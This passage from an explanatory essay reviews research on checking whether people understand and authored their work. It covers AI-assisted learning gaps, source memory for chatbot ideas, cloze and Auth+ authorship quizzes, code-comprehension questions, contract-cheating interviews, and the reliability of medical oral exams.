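*AI-Assisted Learning and the Illusion of Competence* (Tran, 2026), published in the *Journal of Interdisciplinary Studies in Education*, reports a far larger study but has no comparison group of this kind. It covered 1,498 students in 38 classes at a Vietnamese public university, where almost everyone used AI. Their assignments averaged 7.62 out of 10. Tran then removed all devices and tested what the students knew about their own work. In the oral part, students answered questions such as why the argument ran in that order and what evidence supported the conclusion. In the written part, they had about ten minutes to reconstruct the assignment's structure and main claims by hand. They averaged 5.88 on the oral part and 5.21 on the written part. The combined average was 5.55, which is 2.07 points lower than the average for the assignments.

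The two-point gap between assignment marks and recall scores does not establish that students lost understanding by using AI. An assignment mark rewards structure, references and presentation, while the recall test rewards what a student can retrieve in a few minutes, so there is no reason to expect equal scores even from students who wrote every word. If students a decade ago had also averaged 7.6 and 5.5 on these measures, AI would have changed nothing, but if they had averaged 7.6 and 7.0, AI might have reduced understanding considerably. Tran's figures are compatible with either history, and Tran accepts that they show association and not causation. Lehtinen and colleagues found that a third of students struggled to explain programs they had just written, before generative AI could have helped, which is a reason to take the first possibility seriously. Half the assignments in Tran's study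 were also group work, so some students may have faced questions about parts that a classmate wrote.

Tran compares students by their access to AI. The average gap between assignment and recall scores was 2.20 points for those who paid for a subscription and 1.70 for those who used AI only occasionally. Nearly all of this difference comes from the assignments, where subscribers averaged 7.82 and occasional users 7.31. Their recall scores were almost the same, at 5.62 and 5.61. On these numbers, subscribers handed in better work but knew it about as well as occasional users knew theirs, though the two groups may differ in many other ways.

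There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Tran taught the students, marked the assignments and scored the recall tests alone, so nobody checked whether another examiner would have agreed. Some of the published figures conflict. The three access groups together include all 1,498 students, yet each group's average recall score is above the overall average of 5.55, which is impossible. The paper also reports oral scores for every student, although Tran describes selecting about ten students in a typical class of forty.

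The recall scores are more useful on their own than when used to calculate a difference. On Tran's scale, a score of 5 or 6 means basic and partial understanding. If the marking was roughly fair, the average student could give only a partial account of work they had recently submitted. A teacher who questioned these students would have discovered this gap, which is worth knowing about whatever its cause.

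### Remembering whose idea it was

Questioners often ask how signers produced the work as well as what it says. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested whether, after a week, people can correctly say how they produced their work. Their 184 participants thought of five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, recorded each idea in a few keywords, and then expanded it into a sentence. They used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, so that each participant worked in all four combinations.

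A week later, the researchers showed participants their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
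|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had put the chatbot's idea into their own words identified its source correctly less than 50 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. They usually claimed the idea as theirs. They rated their certainty at about 80 out of 100, but their confidence did not predict whether they were right. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that developing an idea makes it feel self-generated. If so, people who take a suggestion and work it out for themselves, as a good teacher might recommend, are among the most likely to misremember where it came from.

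Suppose a questioner asks the hospital's facilities manager who first thought of averaging power cuts over ten years. The manager sincerely answers "I did", but the chat log shows that the AI proposed it. The mistake doesn't prove dishonesty or ignorance, because the manager believes the answer and may fully understand the reason for the ten-year average. Participants often made the opposite mistake when they had an idea themselves and the AI wrote the sentence, crediting the AI with the idea.

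These error rates are probably higher than they would be in an interview about a real report. Participants had to keep track of 40 ideas of a few words each, and during the test they saw only the sentences, not the original keywords. Few had guessed that a memory test was coming. Someone who has spent a month on one report will usually remember its main decisions better.

Participants also had no access to their chat histories, whereas a signer could often consult theirs. Zindulka and colleagues recommend that teachers and reviewers ask for these records rather than rely on people's memory. A questioner who has the log can establish who proposed an idea before the conversation starts, then use the conversation to ask why the signer kept it.

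## Experiments that quiz writers about their own text

When there is no chat log to show who wrote a text, an examiner can test whether the signer knows it better than a stranger would. Researchers have tried this since the early 1980s, first with essays and later with programs. Authors do better on average, but strangers can get many answers right, some authors do badly, and a person who studies somebody else's text beforehand may do as well as its author.

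### Filling in missing words

In 1953 Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze test to measure how readable a text is. The tester blanks out words at regular intervals and asks readers to restore them. Testers usually pick a passage that the readers have never seen, because familiarity raises scores. Glatt and Haertel (1982) used this effect to test authorship, assuming that students can restore words in their own writing far more accurately than in anyone else's. They deleted every fifth word. According to *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026), both honest students and plagiarists could get good scores, but only plagiarists got very bad ones.

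Glatt and Haertel then used Bayes' theorem to convert a student's number of errors into a probability of plagiarism, assuming that 5 per cent of students plagiarise. They had a little evidence for this figure. After the researchers explained the study and promised not to penalise anybody, 3 of the 75 students confessed (Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychlý, 2025, *Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models*).

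An honest student might also score low because they are bad at guessing words. Standing and Gorassini (1986) allowed for this by testing each student on passages from their own essay and from a comparable essay by someone else. Even a poor score of 60 per cent of words restored in their own essay shows some special knowledge of it if the student restores only 40 per cent in the other, but not if they restore 60 per cent in both.

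Standing and Gorassini found the expected advantage in both of their experiments, but concluded that such results could at best clear the innocent and could never prove guilt. This is compatible with Glatt and Haertel's data, in which a very low score was more informative than a high one, if an accuser needs stronger evidence than a defender does. A clear advantage on one's own text may be enough to cast doubt on an accusation, but a probability of plagiarism isn't enough to convict somebody. Still, a plagiarist could get the same advantage by reading the stolen essay closely, so even clearing people this way carries some risk.

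Scores also depend on how hard the text is. Torres and Roig (2005) had undergraduates either paraphrase or plagiarise legal documents, then gave them cloze tests on the texts they had produced about two weeks later. Students who had paraphrased did better, as they must for the method to work. Students also did better when the original document was easy to read, and those who had plagiarised difficult documents had the lowest average. A fixed pass mark would therefore be harsher on an engineer who wrote a dense safety report than on a colleague who wrote the staff newsletter. Standing and Gorassini's second text corrects for this only if it is about as difficult as the first.

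### Choosing better gaps

Deleting every fifth word wastes many gaps on words like "the" and "of", which almost any fluent reader can restore. Foltýnek and colleagues used a language model to choose better words to delete. Their method goes through a document's nouns, starting with the most frequent, and checks how highly the model ranks each noun as a way to fill its own gap. It skips a noun that is the model's first choice, because a stranger would probably guess it too. It also skips nouns outside the model's top 20, on the theory that even the author might not remember such an unlikely word. It stops when it has ten nouns from ten different sentences.

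Many strangers will correctly fill the blank in "The hospital stores its vaccines in a locked ____" if the missing word is "refrigerator". Few will guess "annex", but the author has a fair chance of remembering it.

The researchers recruited 23 friends, colleagues and fellow students, who supplied theses or essays they had written and took tests on both their own writing and other people's. The table compares the results with those of the two older experiments.

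| Experiment | Words deleted | Correct answers by authors | Correct answers by non-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing and Gorassini, first experiment | Every fifth word | 84.3% | 66.4% |
| Standing and Gorassini, second experiment | Every fifth word | 84.5% | 58.5% |
| Foltýnek and colleagues | Ten nouns chosen with a language model | 84.3% | 27.1% |

Authors did about equally well in all three, so the improvement came from making the test harder for everybody else.

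Foltýnek and colleagues calculate that a test of this kind would classify 98.8 per cent of people correctly if one person in ten were not the author. A test that passed everybody would already be right 90 per cent of the time, so two of their other figures are more useful. The test would catch 89.5 per cent of non-authors, and 98.3 per cent of the people it flagged would be non-authors.

All these figures come from a formula that assumes every author has the same 84 per cent chance of restoring each word. Under the formula, a person with four or fewer correct answers out of ten counts as a non-author. An author with an 84 per cent chance per word would score that low only about twice in 1,000 tests. But if an author wrote the text two years ago and has only a 60 per cent chance per word, that author would fail about one test in six. The researchers acknowledge that they did not account for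 how long ago participants had written their documents.

The non-authors also seem not to have read the documents before the test. A student who submits an essay from a chatbot has had the chance to read it, so would probably restore more than 27 per cent of the words.

### A three-minute quiz on a term paper

Auth+, a commercial program, generates authorship quizzes from students' coursework. *How well do students know their writing?* (Quesnel and Stoesz, 2025) studied its use in a third-year computer science course at the University of Manitoba in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The instructor required all 51 students to upload three assignments to the program, and 24 let the researchers use their results. The first two assignments served as practice. After uploading the third, an eight-page term paper, students had about three minutes to answer six questions.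 Some questions asked them to pick out their own sentences from among their classmates'. Others asked them to tell an original sentence from altered versions of it, or to fill in a missing word.

Auth+ flags anyone who scores below 75 per cent, which with six questions means anyone who makes two or more mistakes. The article gives scores for 23 of the 24 students: five made no mistakes, nine made one, six made two and three made three. Nine students therefore scored below the threshold.

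Nobody established whether any of the nine had cheated. Quesnel and Stoesz cite estimates that 2 to 11.5 per cent of students engage in contract cheating, which means submitting academic work that someone else completed. Even at the top of that range, a group of 23 would include only two or three cheats, and students who volunteer for a study of cheating software may well be more honest than average. So at least six of the nine had probably written their own papers. If all 23 students wrote their own, the quiz's specificity was only 61 per cent.

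A quiz this short would fail many authors by bad luck alone. An author with an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will make two or more mistakes in about 22 per cent of six-question quizzes.

Quesnel and Stoesz compared the quiz scores with several other measures to find out what the scores reflected. They used Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The instructor and graders had rated each paper for 28 possible signs of contract cheating, such as irrelevant citations and irregular document properties. If the quiz detects cheating, students whose papers have more of these signs should score lower. They tended to, but the correlation was weak and could easily have been due to chance (τ = −.17, p = .35).

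The researchers found a stronger link with memory. Students had one minute to read a passage about a bank robbery and then answered questions such as how many men burst into the bank. Those who remembered more also tended to score higher on the quiz about their own papers (τ = .39, p = .03). The link between remembering lists of words and quiz scores was weaker and not statistically significant.

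Neither result is firm, because the study had so few students. The researchers checked several possible links, and one of them could reach p = .03 by chance. The signs of cheating are also a poor measure of cheating, because papers with more of them received much lower grades (τ = −.56), so the graders may partly have been rating bad writing. The study therefore doesn't show that Auth+ can't detect cheating, but it gives some reason to worry about honest students who have a poor memory for detail.

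Students had the same worry. Some said that they had a weak memory for particular words, which had nothing to do with whether they had written or understood the paper. They found the quiz harder when a paper was long or they had written it some time before. They also complained that the program made questions out of quotations and references, which were not their own words. Fifteen of the 24 said that using the program made them nervous, and fifteen thought it would deter students from handing in other people's work.

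### Studying the text first

Staff of Auth+ and academics at two universities explain the theory behind the quiz in *Promoting Authentic Authorship and Academic Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that drafting and revising leave episodic memories, which are memories of events a person has lived through, such as cutting a paragraph or changing their mind about a claim. Someone who only submitted the text would have no such memories, and a short timed quiz could reveal that they were missing.

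However, the questions in the Manitoba course were about the finished text, so a student could learn which sentences belonged to the essay by either writing it or reading it. A question about a deleted paragraph would test the theory more directly, but the examiner would need the earlier drafts to mark the answer.

Quesnel and Stoesz then ran laboratory experiments on this problem. They varied whether participants submitted their own writing, another person's or an AI system's, and whether participants could study the text before submitting it. In the preliminary results, people who had studied an outsourced or AI-written text could score high enough to pass as its author. The researchers cite two 2024 conference talks for these experiments and give no scores or sample sizes, so it is unclear how much studying it takes or how often it works. Still, the finding is plausible, because if people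 who remember a passage about a bank robbery do well on the quiz, those who remember a bought essay should too.

*Cognitive Detection of Authentic Student Authorship with AI* (2025) describes a trial by the developers in which five students took quizzes on their own writing, on text they had memorised but not written, and on text they knew nothing about. Including memorised text was a good choice, because a determined cheat would prepare this way. But five students are far too few to show how often memorising works, and the paper's Auth+ authors have a commercial interest in the answer. It is also unclear how many quizzes the students took, because the paper's summary first gives 25 each and then 25 in total.

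Auth+ staff also helped to write *Supporting Responsible AI Use Through Authorship Quizzing and Assistive Video AI* (2026), about a pilot with two groups of students at an Australian university. The students mostly accepted the quiz as a legitimate check, but many failed it, and there were concerns about how much mental effort it demanded. The paper advises interpreting the scores with caution and letting students contest them. A company has little reason to exaggerate how many people fail its quiz, so the high failure rate is credible. As in Manitoba, without independent evidence of who wrote what, it is hard to say how many of the failures were mistakes.

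### Questions about a student's own program

Programming teachers have developed a different kind of quiz. Students can usually look at their program while they answer, so they need to be able to read it but don't have to remember it.

How well people can explain their own work depends heavily on what they are asked. In a 2021 study by Lehtinen and colleagues, a third of students struggled to explain programs they had just submitted. The researchers asked three questions after an exercise on writing a function, a reusable piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. Ninety-five per cent of students could name the function's two inputs, but only 67 per cent could say where those inputs' values came from, and 72 per cent could explain the difference between returning a value and printing it on the screen.

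Among students whose programs passed every automated test, those who answered all three questions correctly earned a median of 98 per cent of the exercise points in the next four chapters, while those who got at least one wrong earned a median of 50 per cent. After a later exercise on loops, the gap was smaller (86 per cent against 71) and may have been due to chance.

Students can get a program working without understanding it by changing things until it runs. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) summarises earlier research in which students who repeatedly gave wrong answers about their own programs had also tinkered more while writing them. Other wrong answers may just be poorly worded, since many students in the 2021 study were answering in a second language. One wrote that a printed value "can't be accessed", which is false as written, though the student may have meant that the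 rest of the program can't use it.

Writing questions for each student by hand takes a long time, so Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021), in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, proposed having a computer generate them from the submitted program. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, tried this with 291 engineering students in Finland who were starting their second programming course. The students wrote a short program to average rainfall figures and then answered two or three multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers kept the questions simple, but 27 per cent of the students got at least one wrong. The data are from 2021, so ChatGPT could not have written these programs either.

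One of the questions asked which words in the program were variable names. Students who got it wrong did no worse in the rest of the course than students who got it right. Another asked which line could send the program to its error-handling code, and a third asked for the purpose of a particular line. Students who got either of these wrong earned fewer points over the course. Only ten students missed the question about purpose, so that comparison is uncertain, but the results suggest that teachers learn more by asking what a program does and why than by asking what its parts are called.

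These questions are a weak test of authorship, because the researchers expect that any student who mastered the first course could answer them about a program somebody else wrote.

Obermüller and Fraser (2025), in *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs*, extended the method to Scratch, a language in which beginners build programs by snapping coloured blocks together. They designed 30 types of question about a program's text, execution or purpose. One asks which block controls how many times a loop repeats. The wrong options are blocks from the same program, so a student who found the loop by trial and error can't just pick the only familiar block. Among 34 ninth graders who were tested, those who answered better tended to be better at programming. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show how many students understood their own programs.

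Obermüller and Fraser's software uses fixed rules to generate questions about a program, so it can work out many of the correct answers from the program itself. Language models can write more varied questions but sometimes get the answers or the questions wrong. *AutoMCQ* (2025) uses a model to write multiple-choice questions about a student's code, warns students that the questions may be incorrect, and uses them only for practice.

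Students who answer without supervision can also give the questions to a chatbot. Frankford, Cikalleshi and Breu (2026), in *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems*, recommend supervised sessions and randomised trace questions. To answer a trace question, a student works out what happens at one point as the program runs, such as the number a counter holds after a loop has repeated three times. Students can't memorise the answer if the computer picks the point at random. A chatbot could probably still work it out, so supervision matters more than randomness.

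### Remembering a text and reasoning about it

Studying a text beforehand undermines recall questions far more than reasoning questions. After an evening studying the refrigerator report, the hospital's facilities manager can answer a fill-in-the-blank question about how often the generator fails without having written the report or understood its implications. A question about how the advice would change for a clinic with more power cuts still tests understanding, which the manager may have gained by studying that evening.

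A university that bans bought essays wants to know who wrote its students' work, so it has reason to keep its quiz questions secret, though students who expect a quiz can still prepare. An employer that allows AI assistance doesn't have this reason for secrecy, because it wants signers to prepare. Quesnel and Stoesz note that even students who avoid detection by studying an essay they bought may learn something about the course.

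Sarne and colleagues' examination at Bar-Ilan University relied mainly on reasoning questions. Students' scores on it did not correlate with the quality of their code (−0.07), but correlated moderately with their average grades across the degree (0.42). The automated tests hardly distinguished between students, since the median score was 100. The examination therefore measured something about the students that their programs did not show. Part of this may have been general ability or skill at writing explanations, which would also raise a student's grades.

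The system also recorded authorship as established in 438 of 461 examinations, although the course allowed students to use AI assistants. Nobody knows how much of the code AI wrote, so the accuracy of these judgments is unknown. A student who had studied AI-written code closely could easily sound like its author.

It is harder to tell whether study improves answers to reasoning questions. The Bar-Ilan students could ask to repeat an examination, and in 58 cases they did. Scores rose by a median of 11 points, and 45 of the 58 improved. The students may have learned how their code worked before the second attempt. But many repeated the examination because they had scored badly, and people who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time anyway. To separate the effect of study from that of luck, researchers could give people an AI-written report, let a randomly chosen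 half study it, and then ask everyone both recall and reasoning questions. If study raised only the recall scores, announcing a quiz in advance would mostly lead signers to memorise.

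## Interviews in contract-cheating investigations

A university that suspects a student of buying an assignment can question the student and compare the answers with other evidence. A teacher can give an authorship quiz to a whole class, but this kind of interview starts from a suspicion, so its results depend partly on how well founded the suspicion was. Deakin University in Australia recorded 1,179 cases of contract cheating in 2024, 45 per cent of all the breaches in its report *Student breaches of academic integrity in 2024*.

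### How well markers spot bought work

The suspicion often comes from the person marking the assignment. In *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) measured how often markers are right. They bought assignments from 13 websites and mixed them with work students had volunteered. Fifteen experienced markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology each judged 20 assignments, 6 of them bought. The markers next attended a three-hour workshop, where they debated four hard-to-classify assignments and learned after each debate whether the assignment was bought. They then judged 20 more.

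| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Bought assignments that markers detected | 58% | 82% |
| Students' own work that markers wrongly flagged | 17% | 13% |
| Flags that were correct | 59% | 73% |

The rise in detection was statistically significant, but the fall in false positives was not. No comparison group judged a second batch without the workshop, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Results also varied a lot between subjects. The two marketing markers detected a third of the bought assignments before the workshop and all of them afterwards, when they had no false positives.

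In an earlier pilot by the same researchers, seven psychology markers detected 62 per cent of bought assignments and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of genuine ones. The larger study suggests that the pilot's false-positive rate was too low. In both studies the markers knew they were looking for cheating. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith describe two other studies in which markers had no such warning and detected no cheating.

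Flags would be less reliable in a course with a smaller share of bought work than the 30 per cent in this experiment. If only 50 of 1,000 assignments were bought, trained markers with the same accuracy would flag 41 of them, along with about 124 of the 950 genuine ones. If the university interviewed every flagged student, three-quarters of those interviewed would have written their own work.

Software may help a little. In a later trial, 24 experienced markers judged similar bundles and then read reports from Turnitin's Authorship Investigate, a program that compares an assignment with the student's earlier writing. They detected 48 per cent of bought assignments before reading the reports and 59 per cent after, with no significant change in false positives. Turnitin paid for the trial and employed one of the researchers, though everyone had agreed beforehand to publish the results regardless.

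The markers in all these studies read texts but did not question anyone, so their error rates measure how accurately markers spot possible cheating from the text, not how accurate interviews are. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith suggest using vivas in suspected cases, with some concern about students who speak English as an additional language, but they did not test vivas.

Universities could avoid some of this investigative work by setting assignments that students are unlikely to outsource. Tracey Bretag and colleagues asked 14,086 students and 1,147 educators at eight universities which assignments those might be. According to *Doing away with essays won't necessarily stop students cheating* in The Conversation, they named in-class tasks, personalised tasks, vivas about written work, and reflections on practical placements. Educators set these least often, presumably because they take more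 time and money.

The survey measured people's expectations, not students' behaviour. According to an article republished by Study International, students ordered every type of assessment from cheating websites, including reflections. Vivas are a more plausible deterrent because it is hard to send somebody else to one. But an examiner who is sure of the speaker's identity may still be unable to tell who wrote the essay.

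### What investigators ask

In May 2026, Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, published *Substantiating contract cheating*, a guide for investigators. It recommends that trained investigators, not the student's own markers, conduct the interview, and that they first read the assignment and the concerns about it. The opening questions are mostly about how the student worked, such as which databases they searched, which computer and software they used, and whether anyone helped. The interviewer also asks the student to explain in their own words what the assignment was about.

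An interviewer who suspects contract cheating asks more pointed questions. The student may have to explain a technical term from the assignment, say where they found a source that the university library doesn't hold, identify the person named as the file's author, or produce an earlier draft.

Only a few of these questions test understanding. TEQSA lists seven purposes for the interview, and the sixth is oral defence of the work. The others are to check that the student knows the rules on academic integrity, check that they can apply them, teach them what they have missed, hear their explanation, gather evidence, and refer them to support such as counselling. Combining these purposes may be kind to students, but it makes poor answers harder to interpret. A student who can't say how to reference a paraphrase may have bought the essay, or may have written it but be bad at referencing.

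The investigator can check the student's answers to the questions about process against records. A file's properties can include its author, creation date and total editing time. Microsoft Word also stores codes for separate editing sessions, which can help show that somebody pasted in large blocks of text. The university's online learning system records when and from where a student logged in.

Suppose a student says she spent two weeks writing an essay on her own laptop, but the file shows six minutes of editing and lists someone else as the author. She might explain that she pasted the final version into a clean document on a friend's computer. The interviewer can ask for the drafts, which should still exist if she is telling the truth. Odd login records can also have innocent explanations, such as travel or a computer shared with housemates.

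Questions about process may be harder for a cheat to prepare for than questions about content, because a student who bought an essay can study it before the interview but usually can't study the university's login records. But honest people can also misremember how they worked, as Zindulka and colleagues found. A false answer is therefore stronger evidence when it concerns something hard to forget, such as whether the student wrote the essay, than when it concerns which database a source came from.

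Students may also be mistaken about how their work was produced. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) *Student Conduct and Complaints Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes cases in which a cheating service relied heavily on generative AI without telling the student who had paid for the work. Such a student could sincerely deny that AI had written any of it.

*Detecting contract cheating in essay and report submissions* (Rogerson, 2017) describes conversations with postgraduates at the University of Wollongong in Australia whose assignments looked suspicious. Rogerson asked some of them to show how they had found their references, making a small allowance for nerves. Students who could not find any of those references again had probably copied or bought the list, or the references didn't exist.

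Rogerson cleared up one suspicion of contract cheating by talking to the student. The student's second assignment was in much better English than the first, which is a common sign of outsourcing. The student explained that their spouse, a native speaker, had edited it. The student's answers to a few questions then showed, as the text alone could not, that the student understood the material very well and could say what had improved between the two assignments.

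### More likely than not

Universities in Australia and Britain commonly decide these cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. In its guide, TEQSA also asks for "clear and convincing evidence", which is a stricter standard in American law, so it is not entirely clear how sure an investigator should be.

Nowak (2026), in *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, interviewed ten members of misconduct panels at the University of York in England. York uses the same standard, but a student may reply to the allegation in writing instead of asking to meet the panel. One panel member said colleagues were very reluctant to rely on an analysis of an essay's language to show that a student had commissioned it. Another thought commissioned essays were undetectable unless the hired writer had plagiarised. All ten worked in the arts, humanities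 or social sciences, so panels in other subjects may be more willing to rely on language analysis.

Taken literally, the standard allows many mistakes. If a panel convicts students when it is only 51 per cent sure of their guilt, and its estimates are accurate, 49 per cent of those students will be innocent. More evidence can reduce this share considerably.

In the course with 50 bought assignments, a flag from a trained marker had a one-in-four chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose a stranger's name in the file properties is six times as common among students who bought their work as among those who didn't. Finding one raises the odds to 6 to 3, or 67 per cent. That is enough to convict, but one in three students with this evidence against them would be innocent. If the student's account in the interview also contradicts the records, and such contradictions are also six times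 as common among students who bought their work, the odds rise to 36 to 3, or 92 per cent.

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. A borrowed computer could explain a stranger's name, a short editing time and unfamiliar software, and an investigator who counted these as three separate clues would become far too confident. TEQSA therefore has good reason to favour several kinds of evidence, from markers, files, login records and the interview, and to treat a marker's suspicion only as grounds for looking further.

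Relying on one kind of evidence can lead to false accusations. RNZ (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University had wrongly accused students of using AI. One paramedic student asked for more evidence than the AI detector's report and received a copy of the original assignment, which was the same as the report but without the highlighting. The university has since abandoned the detector.

### How interviews end

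Before a formal investigation, UNSW contacts students for what it calls a Courageous Conversation. Murdoch and House (2024) explain in *Courageous conversations* that they devised the approach while working there as investigators, after finding the usual process slow, legalistic and often traumatic for students. A case manager sets out the university's concerns, and the student can respond at a meeting or by email.

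Under the current rules in UNSW's *Courageous Conversations*, a student who makes a full admission can expect a zero for the assignment. A student who denies the allegation but is later found guilty can expect to fail the whole course. If the student's response resolves the concerns, the university may drop the case. In *Courageous Conversations*, Ellis (2022) adds that UNSW can rule out expulsion after an admission, and that students who cleared their names appreciated the chance to do so.

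TEQSA describes the approach as highly effective and highly efficient, but Murdoch prepared the TEQSA guide, so this is not an independent endorsement. UNSW's *Student Conduct and Complaints* (2022) provides some evidence of efficiency, reporting that cases in 2021 took an average of 25 business days with a Courageous Conversation and 69 without. But the slower cases typically involved students who declined to meet or denied the allegation, and they would probably have taken longer under any system.

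*Managing breaches of academic integrity* proposes adding a four-stage structure, adapted from medical consultations, to interviews. The interviewer opens the conversation, gathers information, explains and plans, and ends the conversation. This could make interviews more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

Students admitted what they had done in most of the serious plagiarism cases that UNSW decided in 2021. The university gave a zero in 523 cases where students had admitted it, and failed students in a course in 112 cases because they had cheated more than once or had not been truthful. These totals include copying and collusion as well as contract cheating.

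UNSW's *Student Conduct and Complaints* (2023) describes a group of cases that began when an anonymous informant sent the university a recording of a chat held during an engineering exam on Discord, a messaging platform. Investigators identified the students behind the aliases and invited them to talk. Some admitted taking part, two denied it, and the university dismissed two allegations. The report does not make clear whether the dismissed allegations were against the two students who denied taking part.

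An admission is usually good evidence of guilt, and Rogerson found that many students seemed relieved to make one. But the offer of a lighter penalty also gives innocent students a reason to confess, and nobody knows how often they do. For example, if failing a course is five times as bad as a zero for one assignment, an innocent student who thinks the chance of being found guilty is more than one in five would do better to confess.

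### Why these records cannot give an error rate

A high conviction rate could mean that investigators are accurate or that they rarely believe denials. In its report for 2023, UNSW says that its schools referred 232 contract-cheating cases to investigators and that investigators substantiated 232. It also says that investigators substantiated all 166 referrals for misuse of AI. Either every suspicion was correct, the university convicted some innocent students, or the referral figures leave out dismissed cases.

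Appeals don't establish how accurate the decisions were. Students appealed against 42 of UNSW's 909 decisions in 2021. The university upheld three of the appeals, reinvestigated those cases and reversed one finding. In 2023 it upheld two of 43 requests for review, and took this as a sign that its investigations were robust. But those reviews only considered whether the procedure had been fair, not whether the decision was right. Wrong decisions may also go unappealed, because innocent students who have confessed are unlikely to appeal and guilty students who have been cleared have no reason to.

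Suppose a university interviews 100 students suspected of contract cheating, finds 60 guilty and clears 40. The table shows three of the many ways this result could arise. Sensitivity is the share of cheats found guilty, and specificity is the share of innocent students cleared.

| Cheats found guilty | Innocent students found guilty | Cheats cleared | Innocent students cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
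|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 100% |
| 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 90% | 70% |

The university's records would be the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, somebody would have to know which of the 60 were innocent and which of the 40 had cheated.

There seems to be no published figure for the sensitivity or specificity of a live interview about authorship. TEQSA gives none in its guide and notes that published data on universities' investigations are rare, though a measurement may exist that the regulator did not include. Benini and colleagues concede that their own live review is not an entirely certain way to detect misconduct. They also report that Ireland's Higher Education Authority proposed in 2025 that the result of an oral defence should, where necessary, take precedence over the written work.

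UNSW (2025) reported that it imposed 551 course fails for misconduct in 2024, up from 258 in 2023. UNSW did not report how many of these cases involved an interview.

Researchers could measure the error rate of these interviews by adapting Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's method. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith had bought some of the assignments in their study themselves, so they knew which ones were bought. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to write an essay or submit a bought one, let everyone prepare, and pay a bonus to anyone who convinced a trained interviewer that the work was their own. Volunteers with only a bonus at stake would probably be calmer than students who might fail a course, so the study could underestimate how often nervous honest students fail the interview.

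The study would also have to be fairly large. If interviewers cleared all 50 honest volunteers, the true rate of false positives could still plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. At that rate, a university that interviewed 1,000 honest students would wrongly find about 60 of them guilty.

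## How reliable oral examinations are

Researchers can measure the reliability of an oral examination without knowing who deserved to pass, by examining the same people twice or by having two examiners mark the same answers. Medicine has the longest record of such measurements. Specialist colleges use oral examinations to help decide which doctors may practise independently, and a doctor who fails has good reason to ask whether another examiner would have decided differently.

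Reliability also limits accuracy. Suppose a second examination would reverse the result for one candidate in three, although nobody's ability had changed. Each of those candidates would have one wrong result out of two, so at least one result in six would be wrong across both examinations, whatever the examiners were trying to measure.

### Harsh examiners and unlucky questions

Suppose a trainee doctor needs 5 out of 10 to pass an oral exam and scores 4 on a case of kidney failure. Another examiner who heard the same answers might have given a 6. Or every examiner might have given a 4, but the trainee would have scored 7 on a case of pneumonia. The examiners would then have marked correctly but tested too little of what the trainee knows. How well a person does on one case only weakly predicts how well they do on another, which researchers call content specificity.

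A college can reduce disagreement between examiners by training them or adding more, but neither makes up for testing students on too few cases. The college therefore needs to know which problem is larger, and some examinations make this impossible to work out. In the Australian osteopathy course described in *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, each examiner marked only one case. If students did badly on a case, the case might have been hard or the examiner harsh, and no one could tell which from the marks.

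In a generalizability study, each candidate takes several cases, and at least two examiners mark each performance. The researchers then split the variance of the marks (a measure of how widely they spread) into parts. One part comes from some candidates being better overall than others, another from the same candidate doing better on some cases than on others, and another from examiners giving different marks to the same performance.

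*The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) studies the reliability of an examination that intensive-care doctors in Australia and New Zealand must pass to become specialists. In a "Hot Case", the candidate spends ten minutes examining a real patient and ten minutes answering questions from two examiners. Each candidate takes two Hot Cases, with a different pair of examiners for each. The paper analyses 1,184 marks from 592 Hot Cases.

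| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' overall ability | 0.65 | 25.0% |
| Differences between cases | 1.65 | 63.4% |
| Examiners' strictness | 0.09 | 3.5% |
| Other error | 0.21 | 8.2% |

Only the first row is what the college wants to measure. Averaging over two cases halves the variance due to cases, and averaging over four marks divides the examiners' strictness and the other error by four. The reliability of the whole examination is the candidates' variance as a share of what remains:

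0.65 / (0.65 + 1.65/2 + 0.30/4) ≈ 0.42

Researchers usually want at least 0.8 for an examination with such serious consequences.

By the same calculation, extra examiners would help little. Even if an unlimited number of them marked a single Hot Case, its reliability would only reach about 0.28, because they would all be watching the same doctor with the same patient. Hoffman and colleagues project a reliability of 0.80 from either 11 cases with two examiners each (22 marks per candidate) or 12 cases with one examiner each (12 marks).

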